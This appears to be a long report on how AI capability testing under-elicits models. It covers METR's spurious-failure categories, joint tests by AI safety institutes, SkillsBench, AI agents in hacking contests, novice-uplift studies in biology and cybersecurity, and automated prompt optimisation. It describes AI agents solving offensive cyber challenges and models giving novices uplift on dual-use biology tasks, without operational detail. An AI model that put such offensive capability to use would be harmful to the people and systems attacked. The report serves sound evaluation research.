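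How testers sort failures into real and spurious directly affects the score. If a model fails 40 of 100 test runs, a tester who judges 20 of the failures spurious and counts them as successes will report 80%. A tester who judges only 10 spurious will report 70%. This 10-point elicitation gap comes entirely from how they diagnosed the same runs.

METR therefore offers clues for identifying spurious failures. A failure caused by a model's bad habit is spurious if an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, if GPT-4 could be trained to recognise it, and if it keeps recurring in the same direction. Always underestimating how hard tasks are would qualify, but misjudging difficulty in both directions would not. A competent outsider could apply these clues, so the guidelines are a serious attempt to codify what an experienced tester does when reading a transcript.

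METR described its recommendations as reasoned guesses and said that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them, so it is unclear whether they work. It also proposed a good test, in which testers who finish an evaluation declare that they don't expect another team to improve on their score by much, and ideally another team then tries. Comparing the two scores would measure the elicitation gap between two teams, one of which had followed a written protocol.

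### METR's categories on 152 failures

METR's own evaluation of GPT-4o followed parts of the method. METR ran the agent on 77 tasks, and trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. They classed 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. They also sorted the mistakes by theme into 17 types. The five most common types, led by bad reasoning and bad plans, accounted for about three-quarters of the failures.

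This shows that trained people can use the categories. To test whether the written definitions are enough, METR could give them to two groups who had never met its staff and measure how often the groups agreed with each other and with METR's annotators. Agreement would be a better measure than the totals, since two testers could each label half the failures spurious but choose different halves.

METR tested whether one kind of supposedly fixable failure could be fixed. It took ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its reasoning didn't support. The testers rewound each run to the mistake, had the model produce several alternative actions, and continued with the first one that didn't have this fault. They did the same whenever the fault came back. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

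Four of the ten patched runs succeeded, but with so few runs the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The patched runs also got a second chance, and a model that fails a task once sometimes succeeds on another try, so some of the four successes may be due to luck. To check this, METR would have needed a comparison group of runs that it rewound to the same point and let continue without a patch.

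The same experiment suggests that a short instruction can pass on at least one diagnosis. METR showed GPT-4-Turbo, a weaker model, 20 cases in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion, and asked whether the last action followed from the reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo correctly answered "no" in all 20 cases, but a checker that always answered "no" would have done equally well.

METR said it knew of no simple change, the kind a tester could make in a few hours, that would substantially improve its result. No second team seems to have taken up the challenge for GPT-4o, so there is no score for a second team working either unaided or with the guidelines.

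### Three institutes test one model

Several teams have, however, run the same tests on the same model and compared the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in late 2024. (The network has since taken the longer name above.) The benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, which asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer.

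| Institute | GSM8K, first result (%) | GSM8K, final result (%) | SQuAD2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | not given separately | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | not given separately | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but Singapore's score was still 6.5 points below the final American one. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much they let the model write.

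After the correction, 0.2 points of the 6.5-point gap remained, so the collaboration closed 97% of it. This figure combines the codified share and the contact share, because the institutes exchanged written material while their experts also met every week and debugged the code together. To separate the two shares, Singapore would have had to rerun the test after receiving the American code but before discussing it with anyone. That score, P in the notation used earlier, is missing.

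Most of the 97% could probably have been conveyed in writing, since both causes fit in a sentence. It is less clear that an institute working alone would have looked for them. A score of 89.9% on school mathematics doesn't seem suspicious until a colleague gets 96%. The comparison showed that the lower score was suspect, as a developer's published score does for many outside testers, and a team that tests alone can't get that comparison from a manual. This also may not have been an elicitation gap at all, because if the software misread a correct answer, the model had already performed well and the tester had failed to notice.

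SQuAD2.0 is closer to a test of skill. The British and Singaporean institutes used basic instructions. The American team asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for the benchmark. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one. (F1, the measure used, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it falls if either is low.)

Here too the middle score is missing. The institutes discussed the trade-offs between their prompts but reported no British or Singaporean score with the American prompt. Such a run would have been inexpensive and would have shown how much of the 9.4-point gap a copied prompt could close. Like a run with a finished harness, it would not have shown whether the British team had learned to write such a prompt itself. The Americans also spent more time, so unequal effort could plausibly explain the whole difference.

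These results show that competent outside teams with the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points on simple question-and-answer tests. They can't measure any advantage a developer's own staff might have, because all the institutes were outside Meta.

### Agents in a shared set-up

The network's second exercise has little bearing on elicitation because it tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). In the more relevant third exercise, British, Australian and European Union testers ran two open models, labelled E and F, as agents on cybersecurity puzzles. The teams began from a common baseline and then changed one setting at a time (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The paper analyses the results by setting, not by team, so it can't show how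 much of an elicitation gap between teams written protocols would close, but it does measure the effect of some standard written advice.

Advice to make a model reason step by step did not measurably help. On Intercode, the easier of the two benchmarks, Model E solved 67.5% of the puzzles with the baseline prompt, 62.0% with extra reasoning instructions, and 62.8% with step-by-step instructions and a worked example. Model F solved 56.5%, 55.6% and 50.8% with the same three prompts. In a statistical model of all the results, the prompt had no significant effect. AISI's checklist includes chain-of-thought reasoning among the techniques to exhaust, and testers who follow it can expect some of them to fail.

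Removing a tool had little effect because the models found their own way to replace it. When the testers took away the tool for running Python, the models ran Python from the command line, and when they took away the command line, the models reached it from inside Python. A checklist requiring both tools would therefore have raised the scores only slightly.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a tester can't tell from a pass rate whether a model would solve more tasks with better engineering. Seah and colleagues therefore examined how the models failed. Although Model E had used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, the harder benchmark, doubling the allowance hardly changed its success rate.

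The testers then turned this diagnosis into a calculation. For each token limit below the one they had used, they counted the finished runs that had succeeded with fewer tokens. The curve flattened before 1 million tokens on both benchmarks, so more tokens would have been wasted. Any team with logs can draw such a curve without a feel for the model.

They also defined getting stuck in terms that a program can apply. An agent repeats itself if it makes exactly the same tool call three or more times in a row, and its reasoning is stagnant if consecutive steps are more than 75% similar by a standard measure of shared words. Model E's reasoning was stagnant in 55.3% of its runs and Model F's in 3.6%, a difference that an expert might have described as one of character.

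The definitions are cruder than an expert's judgment. One of the report's examples of repetition is an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, but walking north three times may be the right thing to do in a puzzle with a map. A person who reads the transcript can tell whether the agent is making progress, which the rule doesn't take into account.

Written advice can also be wrong. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a short account of the same work, recommends adjusting the temperature for each model, and reports that Model F's accuracy fell as the temperature rose while Model E was largely unaffected. The full report swaps the two models. Someone who knew the testers could ask them which version is right. A reader who had only the short account would adjust the setting for the wrong model, and researchers testing that reader might attribute the lower score to a lack of tacit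 skill.

### Written procedures for agents

The largest experiment on written know-how, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives the instructions to AI agents instead of human testers. It uses 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each task comes with one or more "skills", folders that contain a written procedure and sometimes scripts or examples. People with experience in the field wrote each procedure to cover a whole class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. An agent attempted each task with and without its skills.

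Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. So text written by people who know a job can raise a model's score considerably without changing the model or having an expert present.

Li and colleagues also report that the procedures closed 25.5% of the remaining headroom, which is the distance between the unaided score and 100%. That is the codified share only if an expert could get the model to succeed every time. The score a specialist would reach by working with the same model directly is unknown. If it were 60%, the 16.6 points gained would be 64% of the gap, and if it were 100%, they would be 25%. The experiment could therefore mean that written procedures capture most of the specialists' know-how or only a small part of it.

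The gain is probably somewhat higher than it would be for tasks in general. Reviewers dropped candidate tasks on which the procedures made no measurable difference. Some of the most helpful procedures also specified the file format the automatic checker required, which is knowledge about the test that a specialist in hydrology wouldn't have.

Longer instructions did not help more.

| Style of procedure | Average gain (points) |
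|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 |
| Standard length | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 |

These rows cover different tasks, and people may write more about tasks that are harder to explain. Still, a team that received only the comprehensive kind would have shown a codified share close to zero, and an observer might have concluded that the skill was tacit. An elicitation study should try at least a short and a long version of its protocol before drawing that conclusion. The table is also evidence that the main result does not come from agents doing better with any additional text, since agents given the longest documents did not do well.

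The procedures made the agents worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared the transcripts and found agents following a correct but cumbersome method, abandoning a better approach of their own, or using a solver they couldn't debug. They blame procedures that give a single correct method without saying when to use it, and propose that writers state each method's limits and add a simpler alternative. Elicitation guides have the same problem, since advice to plan first helped Gemini 3.1 Pro on GAIA but hurt Claude Haiku 4.5.

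The hardest thing to write down may be when advice applies. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on the same benchmark under more realistic conditions. In one version the experimenters told the agent to read all the expert procedures, in another they left the choice to the agent, and in a third they mixed in irrelevant procedures from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially from the first version to the last, even though the right text was available each time. A newcomer with many elicitation guides is in a similar position, and an experienced colleague might help mainly by telling them which guidance to read.

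### Procedures that models write

SkillsBench also had agents write their own procedures before attempting the tasks. On the three combinations tested, this lowered success rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while the expert-written procedures raised them by 18.2 to 24.8. One possible explanation is that the experts supplied knowledge that the models lacked.

The comparison is imperfect because some agents never opened the procedures they had written, and writing them took effort that could have gone into the task. *SkillGenBench* (2026) adds that the agents wrote each procedure after seeing the task and used it at once, so the experiment didn't test whether they could write instructions for reuse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, also cites an earlier SkillsBench result with a smaller loss, in which self-written procedures lowered scores by 1.3 points.

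Later work has reversed the ranking. *Skill∞* (2026) uses a system that improves a procedure automatically, starting from a generic text. Its agent succeeded on 45.5% of tasks with no procedure, 42.9% with one it had written itself, 56.4% with the experts' and 60.7% with the automatically improved one. (These figures belong together but not beside the earlier ones. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the set of tasks has changed between versions of the benchmark.)

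The experts' text thus delivered 10.9 of the 15.2 points that some written text could deliver, or 72%. At least 28% of the achievable gain could be written down but was missing from their text. Without the automatic result, one could have taken the experts' best effort as the limit of what writing can do and called the rest tacit. The result shows that the codified share depends on who writes the protocol and how often they revise it. The experts weren't necessarily poor writers, since they had to write for a whole class of problems, whereas the automatic system produced instructions specific to each task.

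### What testers publish

Outsiders can test whether a protocol fails only if enough of it is published for them to try it. SkillsBench meets this standard because its tasks, harness and transcripts are all public. The joint exercises mostly don't. The account of the SQuAD2.0 test describes the American prompt as "prescriptive" but doesn't print it, so readers can't check whether it would produce 82.7 when other people use it. The two models in the third exercise are unnamed, so even someone with the correct version can't apply the findings on temperature to them.

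Testers may have good reasons to withhold details of their methods. A government institute that learns how to get dangerous help from a model can't publish the method, and AISI asks for spaces where testers can exchange practices responsibly. Legal requirements may favor disclosure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible, though a developer could satisfy an auditor without making its methods public.

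Logging every change to a prompt, as the network advises, would help more than describing only the final version. A finished prompt shows what worked, while a log also shows what the tester noticed, what seemed worth trying next and what didn't help. If the American institute had shared such a log for SQuAD2.0, the British one could have rerun each version and found which instructions accounted for the 9.4 points.

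## How quickly newcomers reach expert results

If a written protocol can pass on elicitation skill, it should help newcomers reach expert results sooner. Measuring how long they take is therefore another way to test whether the skill is tacit. No published study seems to have measured this. The nearest evidence comes from hacking contests, experiments on inexperienced users, and records of how people's results change over months of use.

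### Contests open to anyone's agent

In March 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, opened two "capture the flag" hacking contests to anyone with an AI agent. Each challenge in these contests hides a piece of text that entrants can find only by solving it. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) tested whether outsiders competing for prizes would draw out AI abilities that a single in-house team misses.

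Palisade ran the first contest with Hack The Box, a company that hosts such events. The contest had 20 challenges, a 48-hour limit and $7,500 in prizes, and 403 teams registered, nearly all of them human. Versions of the paper differ on ranks and team counts, so the figures here come from the latest version, dated 25 May 2025.

| Agent | Entrant | Solved (of 20) | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
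| CAI | Security startup | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | Leading AI developer | 19 | 30 |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 | 65 |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 66 |

The startup had spent about 500 hours developing its harness. The person behind Imperturbable reported spending 17 hours, and both agents solved 19 challenges. Those 17 hours exclude whatever the entrant had learned about models beforehand, so they can't be treated as the time needed to reach parity. Much of the work was also already done, since Imperturbable combined Claude Code with a modified version of EnIGMA, a published hacking harness. The entrant mostly changed the prompts, for example by telling the model to inspect a task carefully before choosing a strategy.

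The contest was also too easy to separate the best agents. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved everything, and the AI teams all failed the same last challenge. The agents with 19 solutions therefore differ in rank only by speed. FCT was probably Anthropic's entry, since Anthropic reports the same rank and score. The employee in charge was moving into a new apartment and started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic estimates that starting on time would have put Claude 22nd instead of 30th.

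(The accounts also disagree on how many AI teams there were. Hack The Box and Anthropic count eight, and Hack The Box has five of them solving 19 challenges, where the table has four. An eighth agent that solved 19 and finished between 20th and 30th would explain this, and also why Anthropic says it came fourth among the AI teams.)

We know little about the entrants' experience. Palisade invited nine security startups, and none took part, though another startup volunteered. One of three invited research groups accepted, as did one of two leading AI developers, and three individuals got in touch uninvited. People who volunteer for a public contest are probably more confident than the average newcomer. The entrants also chose their own models, so the differences between their scores aren't strictly elicitation gaps.

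The comparison with Palisade's own agents is more informative. Palisade chose challenges that it expected its own harness, React&Plan, to solve about half the time. React&Plan solved 14, more than expected, but four of the five outside agents beat it, and the fifth solved the same number slightly faster. Palisade's other entry, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of contest, solved five more than React&Plan. So the outsiders did show that React&Plan was missing something, but Palisade could also have learned this by testing a commercial product.

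The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was much harder, with 62 challenges and more than 8,000 human teams. CAI solved 20 and came 859th. Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's harness couldn't interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required, so its agents had a fair chance at only about 21 challenges. The 500 hours spent on CAI may have given it an advantage that the first contest was too easy to reveal. Imperturbable didn't enter, so we can't tell whether 17 hours would have been enough.

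Even a developer's staff have to learn how to handle unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in 2025. In one for high-school students, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher was typing the challenges into an ordinary chat window, and it did much better with access to a computer that had security tools. In another, the staff accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of a tool. A study of how long newcomers take to match experts should therefore also time the experts on the new tasks, because the experts' scores may still be rising.

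### Two benchmarks that later teams nearly solved

Scores on old benchmarks show how far later teams improved on earlier ones. *InterCode* (2023) introduced 100 hacking tasks from a practice site for high-school students and reported that GPT-4 solved 40. Google DeepMind later reported solving 24 of 81 tasks with Gemini 1.0, and the EnIGMA team reported 72 of 100. In December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues) reported 81 of 85 with React&Plan.

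These four scores come from different models and sets of tasks, so they don't show how much of the difference between them was due to better technique. But Turtayev and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in the original harness.

| Harness | Attempts per task | Model | Solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | GPT-4o | 26 |
| Original | 10 | GPT-4o | 43 |
| React&Plan | 5 | GPT-4o | 79 |
| React&Plan | 5 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | 81 |

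Technique explains nearly all of the improvement. Of the 55 extra tasks, the new harness accounts for at least 36, repeated attempts for 17, and the newer model, o1-preview, for two. GPT-4o was also newer than GPT-4, but it did worse in the original harness, where GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks.

The improvement took about five weeks, according to Petrov and Volkov, and the techniques were simple and well known. The harness let the model reason before each action, plan partway through, and use software packages it had already tried to use. Removing any one of the tested techniques reduced the number of tasks solved by 2 to 8. The techniques can be described on a page, and the team could have learned them from published papers. The staff weren't necessarily new to elicitation, though, and they improved the agent on the same tasks they used for the final score. The model may also have memorized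 some answers during training. When the team told it to answer without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those looked easy.

One of the faults that Turtayev and colleagues fixed came up again later. The original harness showed the model only its last five actions and cut each result to 500 characters, so they gave the model the full history. More than a year and a half later, a harness that discarded the model's earlier reasoning held down scores on ARC-AGI-3. The general lesson was already in print, but that didn't ensure people would recognise the fault in a new setting.

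Scores rose similarly on CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark from Meta. Meta reported success rates of 5% on one group of tasks and 24% on another. Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, raised them to 100% and 76%. Turtayev and colleagues credit the design of the agent, but they give a comparison that holds the model fixed only for InterCode, so newer models may have contributed here. Project Zero's staff were also experts in security, though not necessarily in elicitation.

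The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern in safety testing. For some models, outsiders have reportedly used harnesses to reveal greater hacking ability than pre-release tests had found. This counts against the idea that only a developer's staff can find a model's limits, but it doesn't show how long the outsiders took or who they had learned from.

### People who do worse than the model alone

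In several experiments, people with little experience got worse results from a model than researchers got by giving it the task directly. The researchers describe their own results as those of the model "alone", but someone had to write the prompt. The gap is therefore between two groups of people using the same model, much like an elicitation gap.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used an LLM, one each for GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and people in the fourth used any method they chose, mostly internet searches. Each group gave 600 responses.

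When the researchers pasted in the whole description, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the group without an assigned model. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as that group.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average. The fall from 95% to 69% happened while people were describing the problem and the model was responding. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out relevant information, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The rest of the fall, from 69% to below 34.5%, happened when people saw a relevant condition but left it out of their final answer.

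Only the first of these losses resembles poor elicitation, and it makes up at most 44% of the shortfall. Even that loss partly reflects gaps in medical knowledge, because people who don't know which symptoms matter may leave some out. The second loss comes from failing to recognise a correct answer. Testers can usually leave that task to scoring software, but it still matters when they pick the best of several attempts by hand.

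One sentence telling participants to paste in the whole description might have closed much of the first gap. The study had no group that differed only in receiving such advice, so it can't show what share of the gap written advice would close.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave people much more time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions over two months, alternating between having access to several models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one longer task each, with or without models.

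Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. But these novices often did worse than the models alone.

| Benchmark | Novices with models (%) | Models alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2 | 60.5 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 41.1 |
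| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 | 10.7 |

On the first two benchmarks, the researchers' plain prompt, with no worked examples, got far better results from the models than the novices did. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the novices were not getting the models' best performance. But most of the novices also tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed doubt when comparing answers from different models. A novice who rejected a correct answer may have prompted the model well but shown poor judgement about biology or about when to trust a model.

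The last row shows the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on less structured questions. But some participants found the full questions online, and the novices could use a research tool that searched the web, so the higher score may come from access rather than skill.

The participants were also new to biology but not always to AI. Some had experience testing models or writing prompts, and a few were expert red teamers, whose job is to try to make systems fail. A study of elicitation would need newcomers who know the subject but have never tested a model.

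*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 novices had four hours of training beforehand. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the set of tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. These percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial is weak evidence about whether models help. The researchers suggest that using a model well may take more prompting expertise than the training gave. Testing this would require groups with different amounts of training.

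### Experience with AI among student hackers

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring skill with models itself. The researchers studied 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour hacking contest with 17 new challenges. They could use an assistant that ran on three of Anthropic's models, and the researchers recorded their conversations with it.

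Participants who reported more experience solving security problems with AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for those who reported little or none. The experienced group also used deliberate prompting techniques much more often. But Tang and colleagues measured experience by the number of security challenges people said they had already solved with AI. Good hackers would score well on that measure even if their prompts were ordinary, so the 35-point difference isn't all due to elicitation skill.

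Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, using the same three models. The best agent would have placed second among the human teams. Whoever designed it had found a better way to use the model than almost all the students did during the contest. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents got up to three attempts at each challenge and could run commands themselves, while the students mostly had to move commands and results between the assistant and their own computers. The students typically ran what the assistant suggested and reported back within 23 seconds, which left little time for judgement.

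One participant with no hacking background still solved several challenges by asking the assistant for explanations and using them in later requests. The participant said afterwards that the main difficulty was not knowing what to ask. Collins calls this mismatched salience, and a colleague or a decent list of questions could help with it.

New tools can also remove the need for a skill before people have time to learn it. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, participants had up to eight hours, and nearly all failed the harder tasks whether or not they could use the leading chatbots of 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same tasks to Claude Code with newer models. It solved each in under an hour, with simple prompts that contained no meaningful security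 knowledge.

The model and the software had both changed, so this doesn't show which made the difference. But it means a time to parity measured with 2025 chatbots could be badly out of date by 2026. For these tasks, much of what users once had to learn may now be built into the product.

### Success over months of use

The people in these studies had hours or days to improve, but companies that run chatbots can follow their users for much longer. In its *Learning curves* report, Anthropic (2026) analysed a sample of a million conversations from February 2026, covering its chatbot and the interface that developers use. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users.

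Conversations with longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. When Anthropic compared users only within the same narrow type of task, the difference shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after Anthropic also accounted for the model, purpose and country. Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, and that early adopters may also have been more sophisticated to begin with.

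Another problem, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that people who get poor results tend to stop using the product, and the data don't include anyone who has left. Their absence can produce the whole difference even if nobody learns anything.

In an invented example, a hundred people sign up, half of whom succeed in 75% of their conversations and half in 55%, so the average is 65%. None of them improves. After six months, 35 of the more successful users remain but only 15 of the less successful. The average among those who remain is (35 × 75 + 15 × 55) / 50 = 69%. These experienced users are now 4 points ahead of a fresh group of newcomers, the same difference Anthropic found with its full set of controls.

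Anthropic could check for this by following accounts from sign-up and comparing each person's later conversations with their earlier ones. It would also have to control for new models, since a person's success may rise because the model got better.

Task difficulty also matters, since Anthropic found in an earlier report that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Comparing within task types reduced the lead of longer-standing users, which suggests that their mix of tasks was, if anything, slightly more favourable to success, even though they bring more educated questions and more work. But they may still bring harder versions of the same task. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, and a conversation can look successful even if the user didn't get what they needed.

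Contests have the same selection problem. Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 had 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the solve rate of teams with agents was 3.2 times that of teams without them among all active participants, but 1.7 times among teams that completed a challenge. Much of the larger gap seems to come from human teams that solved nothing, some of which may hardly have tried. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that experienced teams gained from AI agents while less-skilled ones had weaker outcomes. But the teams chose whether to use agents, and Hack The Box sells AI security training.

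### Drawing a learning curve

To measure time to parity properly, a study would need to recruit newcomers, give them the same model, and test them at fixed intervals on new tasks of equal difficulty. The expert team would take the same tests. Each group's learning curve would plot its average score against its hours of work, and time to parity is the point where the newcomers' curve reaches the experts'.

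Newcomers often approach the expert score slowly, so the study needs a margin within which the two count as equal. One simple curve closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap every hour:

S(t) = D − (D − U) × e^(−kt)

S(t) is the newcomers' score after t hours, D is the experts' score, U is the newcomers' score at the start, and k is their rate of learning. If scores within m points of D count as parity, then

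time to parity = ln((D − U) / m) / k

Suppose, again with invented figures, that newcomers start at 30%, experts score 60%, and the margin is 3 points. One group only practises, a second also has a written guide, and a third has the guide and can work beside an expert. Their learning rates are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 per hour.

| Hours worked | Practice only (%) | With guide (%) | With guide and expert (%) |
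|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 35 | 40 | 47 |
| 40 | 40 | 47 | 54 |
| 80 | 47 | 54 | 59 |
| 160 | 54 | 59 | 60 |
| Time to parity | 230 hours | 115 hours | 58 hours |

Compared with practice alone, the guide saves newcomers 115 hours, and the expert saves them a further 57. At 40 hours a week, newcomers with the guide match expert results in about three weeks. If they needed a year, each model would be obsolete before they learned to test it.

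With a margin of 1 point instead of 3, these times rise to about 340, 170 and 85 hours, so the researchers should set the margin before they see any results.

If the group with only the guide levelled off at 50%, it would never reach parity, however long it worked. That would be stronger evidence of tacit skill than a slow but steady rise. The formula above assumes that everyone eventually reaches parity, so before using it, researchers should check whether scores level off.

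Noise can make newcomers seem to reach expert results sooner than they do. On a test of 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. If the expert level is 57%, a newcomer whose true level is 52% will score at least 57% on roughly one test in six, and will probably do so at least once over many tests. The study could require two such scores in a row, or fit a curve to all the scores instead of using the first one that reaches the expert level.

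The results must include people who give up. If four of ten newcomers reach parity, after 40, 50, 60 and 70 hours, and the other six quit, the average for those who finished is 55 hours, even though most of the group never reached parity. The researchers should report that 40% had reached parity by 70 hours, and ask the others why they quit.

### Why contact changes the meaning of speed

A good apprenticeship may pass on tacit skill quickly, so a skill may be tacit even if newcomers soon reach expert results. Suppose a tester spends two weeks at a developer's office and then gets expert scores. The tester may have picked up tacit skill by working with the staff, or may have learned methods that the developer keeps secret.

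Fast learning counts against tacitness only when the newcomers had no personal contact with experts. If newcomers who have only documents match the experts as quickly as newcomers who also sit beside them, contact adds nothing measurable. The Livermore physicists roughly met the no-contact condition, since they could communicate with their supervisors only in writing. Researchers studying elicitation would have to exclude calls, shared screens and visits, but they could allow written answers to written questions.

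Researchers would also have to ask newcomers about earlier contact. A newcomer to one developer's models may have spent three years testing another's, and could bring tacit skill from that job. That person's first week would look like very fast learning from documents. The same problem arises with someone who knows a developer's staff socially or has worked with a team that does.

Products make isolation harder to define. The person behind Imperturbable may never have met anyone from Anthropic, but Claude Code contains a lot of work by Anthropic's engineers. A second round with a plain harness, or with a model that the product doesn't support, would show how much the tester can do without the product.

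Slow learning without contact with experts is harder to interpret, because the guide may be poor or the newcomers may lack basic programming skills. Comparing them with a group that has the same guide and access to experts would help show whether programming skills are the problem, since newcomers who lack them should struggle in both groups.

Organisers of contests like Palisade's could easily collect some of this information by asking every entrant at registration how long they had worked with models, which guides and harnesses they had used, and whether they had ever worked alongside a developer's staff. If entrants also logged their hours and used the same model, organisers could estimate roughly how long people with and without that contact take to match expert results.

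## Automated elicitation as a test of what can be specified

When people do badly with a written guide, it is hard to tell whether the guide is poor or the skill is tacit. Some researchers have therefore used a program to find prompts, giving it a goal, a way to score attempts, and a search procedure. If the program's prompt works as well as an expert's, the result can't have depended on the expert's unwritten skill, because the program didn't have it.

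Even if a program matches an expert's results, the expert may still have used tacit skill to get them. A calculator likewise finds the right product without showing how people multiply in their heads. But a regulator mainly cares about the result, since an outside team that can run the program no longer needs the expert. It is harder to argue that the skill has been specified when the program contains a language model, because that model learned from a huge amount of human work, some of which may have been elicitation.

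### How a program improves a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that rewrites prompts by trial and error. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies a simple starting prompt, practice tasks, a scoring rule, and a limit on the number of runs.
2. The program divides the tasks into one set for finding faults and another for choosing between prompts.
3. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few tasks from the fault-finding set. It saves the model's output, the score, and any feedback, such as error messages.
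4. A language model goes through these records, works out which instructions led to failures, and rewrites the prompt.
5. The program runs the same few tasks with the new prompt. If the score rises, the new prompt joins the pool, and the program scores it on all the tasks in the other set.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has used up its runs, then returns the prompt with the best average.

In step 3, always picking the prompt with the best average could waste every run on refining one idea. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1 and 2, and prompt B solves only task 3. Although A has the better average, the program keeps both because B solves a task that A fails. It picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best. It would drop a prompt that solves only task 1, because A does at least as well on every task. On four benchmarks, this rule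 raised a small model's average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the program always picked the current best. A few lines of code here decide when to leave a promising idea and try another, which sounds like a matter of experience.

The program raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2. It expanded one starting prompt, a single line asking for a search query, into a page of advice, including what to do when the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region.

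Prompts that the program developed with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, also worked for GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average to 62.0. That increase was 74% of the gain from prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The prompts therefore come close to meeting the definition of codified knowledge, except that a second model used them instead of the competent stranger.

In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote code for a new type of AMD chip and was scored on how fully the code used the chip's parallel hardware. The model reached 4.3% on its own and 16.3% when it could search the technical manuals. With GEPA, which looked up the parts of the manuals relevant to each error, the model reached 30.5%. A single prompt produced by GEPA brought it to 26.9% without the manuals. The agents with thousands of written procedures struggled to choose which guidance to read, and matching guidance to error messages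 seems to help. But Agrawal and colleagues call these results early, and GEPA developed its prompts on the same tasks used for scoring.

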